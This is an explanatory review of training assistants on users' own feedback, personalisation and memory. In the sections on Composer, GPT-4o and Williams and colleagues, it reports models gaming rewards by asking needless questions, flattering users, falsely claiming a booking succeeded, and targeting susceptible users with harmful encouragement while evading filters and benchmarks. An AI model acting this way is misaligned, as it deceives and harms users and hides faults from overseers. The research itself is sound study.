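Training reinforces tokens that the hint makes more likely and discourages those it makes less likely. Suppose the model would open an email with "Hey" 10% of the time, but only 1% of the time after reading the tenant's complaint. The signal for "Hey" is then ln(0.01/0.10), or about −2.3. If her next message were an unrelated arithmetic problem, the probabilities would hardly change and the model would learn almost nothing from it.

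The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for signs of feedback. The earlier selection contained about 20,000 conversations, but 6,000 ended after the first answer and so had no user reply to learn from. Qwen3 8B improved on all five benchmark measures, by between 0.8 and 2.6 points. Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding requests. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3 8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard requests.

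The gains are modest, but they came from raw conversations that no reward model had filtered, and the random sample did little damage. Training Qwen3 4B simply to imitate the answers in the same conversations halved its AlpacaEval score, so the improvement must have come from the users' reactions, not the answers.

The benchmarks can't show whether the people who wrote the messages would have been better served. One of the researchers' examples is close to the tenant's. A user asks for a friendly email to a teammate, then wants it in a formal, professional tone, and the method penalises "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". Kleine Buening and colleagues present this as teaching the model to write work emails more formally in future. That is sensible if the model serves only this user, but in a shared model it makes one person's preference the default for people who wanted something friendlier. The researchers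 also tested adaptation to individuals, but with simulated users. They warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer a model towards harm.

### Estimating which users' votes to trust

Cai and Li tackle careless voting by changing where the two answers come from. They take one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model's answer most of the time, while someone who clicks at random will choose each about equally often. The probability that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

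1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a careless one 50%.

A single user's record is noisy. In 50 votes, a careless user could easily pick the stronger model anywhere between 36% and 64% of the time. Cai and Li therefore estimate everyone's attentiveness together with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users and combines that guess with each person's votes to estimate that person's attentiveness. It then revises the guess to fit the estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

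In their experiment, 400 simulated users cast 50 votes each. The researchers kept the 80% who seemed most attentive and trained Qwen2.5 7B on their votes. On one set of requests, this filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67%, and from 58% to 64% with a different mix of users. On another set, the gains were 6 points and 1 point. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless voters then look alike.

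The formula alone can't separate a user's attentiveness from their taste. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with μ at 1. The main analysis therefore assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts, so outside raters would set the standard for a reliable user.

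This is a serious problem for people with unusual needs. Suppose a careful user wants short, plain answers, and the stronger model suits her only 55% of the time. With μ at 0.74, her estimated attentiveness would be about 0.21 (0.05/0.24), and the filter would probably discard her votes as careless. The experiment couldn't detect this error, because one reward model cast all the attentive votes, so every attentive user had the same taste. Cai and Li propose grouping similar users or considering the content of their requests. Either would help, but the developer would need to know which users are similar before it knew what they wanted.

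### What a code editor learned from its users' actions

The company behind the code editor Cursor has published two accounts of training on what programmers do with a model's output. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

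0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent unless p is above 25%. This gives it a sensible option when the code doesn't reveal what the programmer intends to do next. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the training mostly removed interruptions that nobody wanted.

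*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits whole programs. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions, all in about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are Cursor's own figures, without margins of error, and they measure things close to what the training rewarded. However, they reflect what real requesters did with the work, which few other results on this subject do.

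Composer also learned to ask too many questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to avoid risky edits by asking for clarification. The developers noticed the number of edits falling and changed the reward. Outside raters tend to favour assistants that answer at once, while this badly designed reward, based on users' actions, produced the opposite fault. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward encouraged it to ask whenever the task was hard.

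They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than with simulated ones, because people trying to get work done will object. That is plausible for code, where users soon notice a broken program, but less reassuring when the trick is to please the user.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

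OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI considered these votes often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that the votes had probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

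OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company did not publish a comparison with and without the votes, so the episode can't show how much of the flattery came from the votes. It fits other evidence, including HUMAINE's finding that users vote slightly more often for more sycophantic answers.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their votes, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. The results looked good, but they provided little independent reassurance because the model had been trained to earn users' votes. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could support their concern, and it released the update because users seemed to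 like it. The testers, who were judging conversations on behalf of others, had noticed a fault that the requesters' own ratings didn't show. Hindsight ratings from the requesters might have shown it too.

### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied a worse version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. In another, users asked an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and only the assistant could see the error.

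Simulated users who wanted encouragement rated the AI therapist highly for encouraging them, and within a few rounds of training it learned to do so. The booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't. This can happen even when the user isn't gullible. The requester knew exactly which ticket he wanted, but he rated the answer before he could find out that he didn't have it.

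The researchers then made the therapy simulation more realistic by reducing the share of users who reward harmful answers. When only 2% did so, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. This maximises the reward, since most users would rate the harmful answers poorly. It also hides the problem in averages. At that share, the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

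Attempts to prevent this had mixed success. Adding standard safety data barely improved the therapist assistant's behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations with harmful answers worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying and instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about their destination, and the filter often missed this.

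A language model simulated all the feedback. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the susceptible users' backgrounds to suggest they were easily led. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users, but not how many exist or how they vote in practice. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small minority behaves this way in some settings, which is hard to dispute for a product with hundreds of millions of users. They found similar behaviour after training Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also point to a study that year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings became better at convincing real outside raters that wrong answers were right.

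The later GPT-4o episode was an informal test with real users and real votes. It supports the general concern about flattery, but OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out susceptible people.

Williams and colleagues give a reason to expect more of this when users rate the answers than when outside raters do. An assistant usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share. A user reveals a lot about herself in the conversation she then rates. The assistant can use that information to infer what the tenant needs, but it could also use it to learn what she likes to hear.

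### Faults removed and faults added

Feedback from the requester removes the need to guess what they meant, which adding more outside raters can't do. A tenant who rejects a friendly draft because they wanted a formal notice isn't mistaken about what they wanted. But the feedback comes only from users who respond. When some users stay silent and others respond often, it can misrepresent what users in general want as badly as an outside rater's wrong guess would.

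Training on users' own feedback leaves some faults in place. Adding up votes from different requesters still ignores how much each person cared, and the best single answer to an underspecified request is still wrong for some of the people who send it. A correction can fix the second problem if the assistant keeps it as information about that person. When developers use it only to change the answer to the original wording, as Liu and colleagues did, it can make the assistant worse for others.

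The new faults (careless votes, flattery and manipulation) arise because a requester knows what she meant but not necessarily whether the answer is true or good for her. Most of the remedies bring back outside judgement, through Jin and colleagues' reward model, Cai and Li's expert labels, the filters that Williams and colleagues tried, and OpenAI's testers. That is reasonable if requesters and outsiders each judge what they are in a position to know. For example, the tenant should decide whether the email is a friendly note or a formal notice, and someone else can check whether the notice meets the council's rules. The filters in these experiments instead score the answer as a whole, so they can discard a requester's correction either because it is harmful or only because most people would have wanted something else.

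## Studies of fitting help to one person

When the tenant rejects the friendly draft and asks for a formal notice, an assistant with a memory can record either that she likes formal emails or that she is preparing a complaint about the boiler. Liking formal emails would be a lasting preference, which holds across many requests. The complaint is part of the intent behind one request, and the record of it goes out of date once the boiler works. Similarly, wanting short answers is a lasting preference, while needing one sales figure for tomorrow's meeting is a momentary intent.

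Research on personalisation mostly focuses on people's lasting preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that personalised reward models generally rely on persistent user identifiers or logs of past interactions. Both are suited to learning what stays the same about a person across requests.

### A correct profile and a wrong reading

Suppose the assistant has a profile of the tenant, drawn from two years of her emails. It correctly lists a preference for short, warm messages, which are what she wants to send her landlord nine times in ten. The profile raises the value of the friendly draft from 0.7 to 0.9. The clarifying question is worth 0.8, so an assistant that maximises average value stops asking it once it has the profile.

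Over ten emails, this raises the total from 8 to 9. But on the tenth, the boiler complaint, the friendly draft is worth nothing, while asking the question would have been worth 0.8. The profile is accurate about her but lacks the three phone calls, and it has made the assistant confident enough not to ask about them.

The profile would still be useful once the assistant knew which email she needed, because a formal notice can also be short. A memory of past conversations can also hold more than tastes. If she mentioned the council last week, the assistant may already have a record of her intent, provided it can tell that the remark is relevant to today's request.

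### How a reward model takes account of the user

A user-conditioned reward model takes as input the request, the answer and some information about the user. Researchers supply this user information in three main ways.

The simplest way to fit help to one person is to put a written profile of them in the prompt beside the request. Another is to show several pairs of answers in the prompt, marking which one the person preferred in each, and leave the model to work out the pattern. *FSPO* (2025) trains models to personalise from a handful of such examples.

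The third is a learned vector, a short list of numbers for each user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write user i's reward as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢJ φJ(x, y)

The functions φ are the same for everyone and score an answer on qualities such as formality or conciseness. The weights λ belong to one user. If φ₁ measures brevity and φ₂ measures warmth, the friendly draft might score 0.9 and 0.8, and the formal one 0.3 and 0.1. For a tenant with weights of 1 and 2, the weighted totals are 2.5 for the friendly draft and 0.5 for the formal one. Under the model, this difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that she chooses the friendly draft.

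Her weights don't depend on the request, so the model makes the same prediction whether or not she is preparing a complaint. If she then chooses the formal notice, the model can only lower its estimate of how much she cares about warmth, and it will give warmth less weight when it scores her next birthday message.

To learn the functions, Shenfeld and colleagues need several people to judge the same pairs of answers. They arrange the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each pair, and look for a few underlying qualities that explain the votes. Requesters who judge answers to their own messages rarely produce such a grid, because each of them sees different answers. PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings from their own conversations with models, had no such overlap, so the researchers used language models to fill in the missing votes. This way of personalising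 a model for one user therefore starts from the judgements of outside raters, real or simulated.

*P-GenRM* (2026) describes a design that infers a changing persona and matching criteria for judging answers, instead of treating the persona as fixed. The criteria could then change with the task, but the design can't identify a purpose that appears in neither the request nor the user's history.

### How many choices a profile takes

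Pitis and colleagues tested how many of a person's choices a model needs to infer a profile of them. GPT-4 Turbo played five invented people and voted on pairs of answers as each would. It then read between 2 and 32 of one person's votes and wrote a profile, which the context-aware reward model used to predict that person's other votes.

| Simulated user | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
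|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| Third user | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Fifth user | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

The researchers conclude that 16 to 32 choices recover most of the benefit of the true profile. On average, 32 choices recovered 85% of it. The third user gained the most, because the reward model's default assumptions conflicted with that user's tastes and did worse than chance. The fifth user had less to gain from the true profile, and 32 choices recovered only about half of that benefit.

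Real people would probably need more, because one model both cast the votes and inferred the profiles, and a simulated user who follows a written description is more consistent than a person. Even with the true profile, the reward model failed to predict about a fifth of the votes. The same model had done much better with context written for each request. The tests differ, but Pitis and colleagues think the pattern supports their view that more specific context makes preferences easier to predict.

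Thirty-two choices is also a lot to ask. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which studies how to adapt reward models to people with little data, used 1,287 participants from PRISM who had an average of six conversations each. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of choices needed by selecting each pair based on how uncertain the model still is about the user's weights. Fifteen comparisons selected this way did as well as more than 40 random ones.

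### Tests with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues then tried their method on 28 volunteers. For each of 30 prompts, each volunteer chose between two answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%.

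That is a real gain over a good general model of its day, for a few minutes' effort. But the study compared the adapted answers only with GPT-4o's ordinary answers, not with answers adapted to other volunteers, so some of the gain may come from changes that anyone would have liked. The researchers also supplied the prompts, so the volunteers didn't need the answers for anything, and the test could measure their taste in style but not whether the method found their intent.

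A preliminary study in *FSPO* supports the same conclusion. After labelling some pairs of answers, participants preferred the personalised answers to the base model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on demonstrations 72% of the time. Both models are weaker baselines than a leading commercial assistant.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared learned weights with profiles that PRISM's participants had written themselves. Answers based on the written profiles beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while answers based on the learned weights did so 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. This may mean that people's choices show their preferences better than their own descriptions do, but language models supplied the extra votes in this data and also judged the final answers. That gives an advantage to a method fitted to simulated choices, and the participants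 themselves might have preferred the answers based on their written profiles.

Many other results involve no people. Part of *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) used publicly available reward models as the "users". This is a fair test of whether a method can adapt to an unfamiliar pattern of votes, but a reward model has no task of its own that it needs help with.

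### Imitating one outside rater

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can predict one person's judgements of paired answers. The researchers collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators. Half the judgements were about which answer was more helpful and half were about which was less harmful, and annotators could also choose "neutral". Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers gave four language models one to eight of a person's past judgements, with or without the explanations and a log of clicks and reading times, and asked them to predict that person's other judgements.

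In the best setup, which used eight past judgements with explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the annotator 55.8% of the time on helpfulness and 58.1% on harmlessness. That was 5.8 and 9.9 points better than with no examples. Across all setups, the average gains were only 1.4 and 2.8 points. Adding the click logs usually made predictions worse.

Examples from the person whose labels were being predicted worked better than examples from someone else, by 4.4 points on helpfulness and 2.8 on harmlessness, so the model did pick up something individual, though not much. PersonaJudge did not significantly outperform always predicting the person's own most frequent label. When an annotator had disagreed with the majority, PersonaJudge gave the right label 36% to 37% of the time. The researchers point out that predicting the majority's label would always fail in those cases, but picking one of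 the three labels at random would succeed 33% of the time.

Ten annotators worked on both tasks. Those who often chose "neutral" on one task tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73), but those who were easy to predict on one were not consistently easy to predict on the other. The stable trait the researchers found was therefore a rating habit. This may help explain why HUMAINE's researchers gained so little from participants' earlier reasoning.

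The annotators were also judging other people's conversations. A perfect imitation of the contractor who preferred the friendly email would also choose it, for the same mistaken reason. A developer could use PersonaJudge to find out whose views its ratings leave out, but PersonaJudge would need requesters' own judgements, and their purposes, before it could replace a requester.

### Inferring a goal from what someone expects

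A person's expectations about what will happen next can reveal an intent that a profile misses. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, give the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays at once from her current account and leaves her overdrawn. With information about the steps she expected, it could have inferred what she left unsaid.

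The researchers turned this into a test with 500 formal planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each problem had between two and six goals, and they removed some of these from the instructions. They also gave the imaginary user a few false beliefs about the starting situation, then computed the plan she would expect. The models received the plan, the true situation, the user's beliefs and the remaining goals, and had to name all the goals.

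In a second experiment, the models first asked questions, and another language model with access to the goals answered as the user. The table shows how often two mid-sized open models found every hidden goal without adding a false one when the final question had the same wording.

| Type of problem | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
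| Stacking blocks | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Serving snacks | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Delivering packages | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Directing rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Directing satellites | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Finding part of the intent was easier than finding all of it. Without questions, Qwen named between 44% and 75% of the individual hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. But an email that meets only two of the tenant's three needs may still fail with the council.

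No model asked a question unless the researchers told it to, but this is weak evidence of reluctance because the prompt asked for the goals directly. In the more informative second experiment, questions helped Gemma on every type of problem, though barely on the satellite problems, and did little for Qwen. After the exchange, both models added false goals to more of their answers, with Qwen's share rising from about 11% to 36%. The simulated user's replies were partly responsible. Some listed every goal outright, which left nothing to infer, and some made false statements, such as that the incomplete list of goals was exhaustive. The usefulness of clarifying questions, the other main source of intent, therefore depends on the quality of the replies.

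### Memory and agreement

Commercial assistants now often carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used real histories to measure how this affects sycophancy. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models each student's history, or a memory profile based on it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts.

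The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts by people who, according to other readers, had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. An LLM judge classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
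|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a summary of the history had a much larger effect than the history itself. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. If so, developers could reduce the problem without giving up memory.

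The students had not asked for this advice, and the experiment did not use the original posters' histories. It therefore shows how memory changes a model's answers, but does not measure how often students received bad advice about their own lives.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used invented users but defined inappropriate agreement more strictly, counting it only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Across 14 models, placing a matching one-paragraph profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Someone else's profile changed the rate very little, so the presence of a profile alone did not explain the increase. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

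The total increase fell to 2.4 points when a long run of unrelated science and coding questions separated the profile from the message. This is another possible reason for the gap that Jain and colleagues found, since a short profile is closer to the question than most of a two-week history is.

Neither study measured whether the same memory made answers more useful to the person it described, so their figures show the drawbacks of using it but not any benefits.

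### Assumptions carried over from the past

Memory can also bring irrelevant facts into an answer. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one area of life inappropriately affects an answer about another. An assistant that remembers the tenant's dispute might, for instance, add a deadline and a demand for written confirmation to a note to her daughter's teacher.

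*OP-Bench* (2026) traces such errors to two stages. Memory systems tend to retrieve something even when nothing stored is relevant, and the model then pays too much attention to the retrieved material and too little to the user's query. A developer could therefore reduce these errors by letting the system retrieve nothing in such cases.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tried the simpler remedy of sorting stored memories by area of life instead of presenting them as one list. They changed neither the memories nor the model. Across seven models, their best arrangement reduced leakage by 8.8% on average and kept the memories useful.

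Sorting wouldn't help with the boiler email, because the preference "Likes to keep things friendly with her landlord" is true, belongs under housing, and looks relevant to the request. The assistant would need to notice that a lasting preference may not apply today.

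## Whose judgement should define helpfulness

Suppose a developer knew which draft of the boiler email an outside rater picks, which one the tenant picks when she reads them, and which one she wishes she had sent once the council has dealt with her complaint. If these choices differ, which one to train on depends on why anyone's judgement should count, and better measurement can't settle that.

### Why a rater's vote should count

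In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Under evidence, they help the designers learn facts, such as whether a dose is correct, or what a community believes or prefers. Under authority, they have the right to decide because they represent the public and because the designers have agreed to let them. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

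The role affects how a developer should run the rating.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the votes | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement among raters | Usually by majority |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement among raters | Usually by majority |
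| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement, since members differ | By keeping the percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Not by agreement, since members may differ | By whatever method is fair |

Under extension, the rater who picked the friendly email made a mistake only if the designers would have picked the formal one. Designers who saw only the tenant's sentence would probably have picked the friendly email too. But designers' preferences can refer to what someone else wants. OpenAI's researchers said they had aligned InstructGPT to their own preferences, yet they told raters to infer what the prompt's writer intended. Coyne argues that in such cases, developers should choose raters for their ability to track what the designers' preferences refer to. Here that is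 the requester's intent, so by that standard the vote for the friendly email was wrong.

If ratings are evidence of what this tenant wanted, the tenant's word should outweigh any number of contractors' votes, because the contractors were poorly placed to know. The same votes might still be good evidence of what tenants in general want. In that case, a developer who finds that 70% favour the friendly email should preserve that figure rather than treat the friendly email as everyone's preference.

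If raters' judgements carry authority, a representative panel could decide that assistants should treat a request for an email with no stated tone as a request for a friendly one. Developers would then have a reason to follow the rule even if they disagreed with it, but the rule wouldn't change what this tenant wanted. Most raters don't have this authority. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has any, and contractors who passed a screening test are not a random sample of the public.

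Coyne would leave style, such as whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral, mainly to the designers, because the company has property rights in its product and a reputation to protect. This argument is persuasive for the assistant's own voice, but not for an email sent under the tenant's name.

Raters may also not know which role they have. OpenAI's instructions asked them to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that raters could judge this by company policy, by community standards or by their own views. One contractor might choose the email OpenAI would like, another the email most tenants want, and another the one she would send herself. Adding up their votes would mix answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

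LLM judges combine a developer's judgement with evidence from a model's training text. The developer writes the principles, and the model applies them using what it learned from that text. The text is evidence of what words mean, but not of what a particular requester wants.

### Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests

A developer also has to decide what standard raters should judge an answer by. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests.

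The tenant's instruction is her one sentence about the boiler. Her intention is to create a record for the council. If a developer infers her preferences from her behaviour, they are whatever she picks when she sees the drafts. Gabriel separates these preferences from those a person would have if she were informed and rational. Her interests are what is good for her, whatever she thinks. The friendly email might serve them better if it would get the boiler mended sooner than a complaint would.

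The main candidates for a training target fit into Gabriel's scheme. One candidate, the reasonable reading, is the instruction as a sensible stranger would understand it. Another, the requester's intent, is what he calls an intention. A third, her considered judgement, is what she would think of the answer if she knew the relevant facts and had time to reflect, which is close to an informed preference. It is still her own judgement, so it can conflict with her interests.

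### The arguments for each target

An assistant that sees only the tenant's sentence can't take her phone calls into account. Rewarding it for matching a purpose that its input doesn't reveal may only teach it to write formal notices for everyone. Something similar probably happened when Liu and colleagues trained models on answers shaped by users' complaints. Rewarding the assistant for following a reasonable reading of the request avoids this. Anyone can check an answer against the wording, and users can learn that they will get a friendly email unless they ask for something else. This standard also doesn't change when a user would rather hear praise, whereas users' votes slightly favour sycophantic answers.

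The argument from limited information explains why the assistant wrote the wrong email, but the tenant still has the wrong email. It supports using a reasonable reading only as a way to serve people's intents, by considering what people who write this sentence tend to want and how much their needs differ. The assistant should therefore drop the friendly reading as soon as it learns about the phone calls. The arguments about predictability and flattery are stronger because they would still apply if the assistant knew more.

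The case for training on intent is that an assistant helps a particular person. The tenant didn't ask what a typical tenant would send, and a well-written answer to someone else's request is no use to her, even if many raters admire it. Training on intent also doesn't have to reward whatever pleases her. She can write down that she needs a record for the council before she sees any drafts, and an outside judge can then compare the drafts with her note. But her intent can rest on a mistake, for example if she wants a record that the council will accept and wrongly believes that a text message will do.

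Such mistakes are the main reason to prefer considered judgement. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, shoppers became much less satisfied with the assistant trained on immediate ratings once they learned what they had bought, so their first ratings were a poor measure of how much it had helped.

Later judgements reflect luck, since a bad notice can look good if the landlord happens to mend the boiler the day after receiving it. Someone also has to decide which facts to show the tenant and how long to wait before asking her. A developer who dismisses her objections on the grounds that she would change her mind if she knew more is no longer consulting her.

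Different parts of an answer can have different targets. Coyne recommends splitting qualities such as helpfulness into separate parts, each with suitable raters and instructions. This costs more, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh the parts when they conflict.

### A strong coffee and a missing thesis

Suppose a man asks an assistant how to make the strongest possible coffee at home, but doesn't mention his heart condition, which makes a lot of caffeine risky for him. An outside rater would reasonably assume he wants a recipe and give a good one a high score. The man would too, because he wanted a recipe. Replacing the outside rater with the requester therefore would not change the score in this case.

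His considered judgement might differ. If he didn't realise that strong coffee was a risk, he would probably wish the answer had included a warning. If he knew and had decided that one strong cup on Sundays was worth the risk, he would be happy with the recipe as it was. Only someone who put his interests above his own decision would then object to the recipe.

If he had asked how much coffee is safe to drink, he would have meant how much is safe for him, given the condition. The usual limit for healthy adults would not answer that question, although it is a reasonable answer to the words he wrote.

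Whichever target is used, the assistant can't treat him differently from other people who send the same words. But the choice of target affects whether a recipe with a one-line caution should score higher than the recipe alone. Suppose one in 50 people who ask has such a condition, and the target averages what all of them would want on reflection. The caution is then worth including if it helps each person with the condition more than 49 times as much as it bothers each of the others. That is plausible for a serious risk to the heart but much less likely for each of a dozen rarer conditions, and listing them all would make the recipe hard to find.

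In the other case, a student tells an agent to delete everything on her desktop except the photos so that she can find her thesis. The thesis is on the desktop, so following her words exactly would delete it. A reasonable reading, her intent and her considered judgement all favour keeping it. Any careful outside rater could see this, so the example shows a problem with literal compliance, not with outside raters. But an automatic check that only photos remained would reward the agent for deleting the thesis.

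The old lecture notes on the same desktop are a harder case. She told the agent to delete them, but she could find her thesis without deleting them. She may want them gone, or she may have forgotten they were there. Moving them to a separate folder and telling her would do little harm either way.

### When people have no settled preference

All of these targets assume that someone has a judgement for the developer to discover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often untrue. They cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions they had no real opinion on, or formed preferences on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

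Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in PRISM's ratings of chatbot answers and in PluriHarms, a collection of prompts that annotators rated for harmfulness. Both use a 100-point scale. They found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

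The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of instability, because 392 of its 673 comparisons were between prompts that the researchers thought should receive different scores. In the 281 comparisons between equivalent prompts, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

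In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person had given different scores to an identical answer to the same prompt. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, where no preference lay behind the rating, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of the 14, a neutral answer about whether Kanye was a good role model received both 87 and 54. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. These counts cover only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings lack a preference.

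Inconsistency also affected PluriHarms' overall results. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain some of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such annotators would improve reward models.

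Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters for choice blindness, the psychologists' term for failing to notice that someone has switched your choice. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, described it as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. The workers did not point out the switch in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

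This result doesn't show that the workers had no preferences. The page displayed only one answer, so they had to remember the wording of texts they had no personal stake in. In 34.5% of cases, their explanation fitted the answer they had originally chosen, not the one on the screen. It fitted the switched answer in 21% of cases and was too vague to fit either in 35.5%. Many workers had apparently remembered a reason for their choice even though they missed the switch. Wu didn't ask them to make the same choices again, which would have tested stability more directly. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference data, because the workers voted before the switch and ordinary rating tasks don't include a switch.

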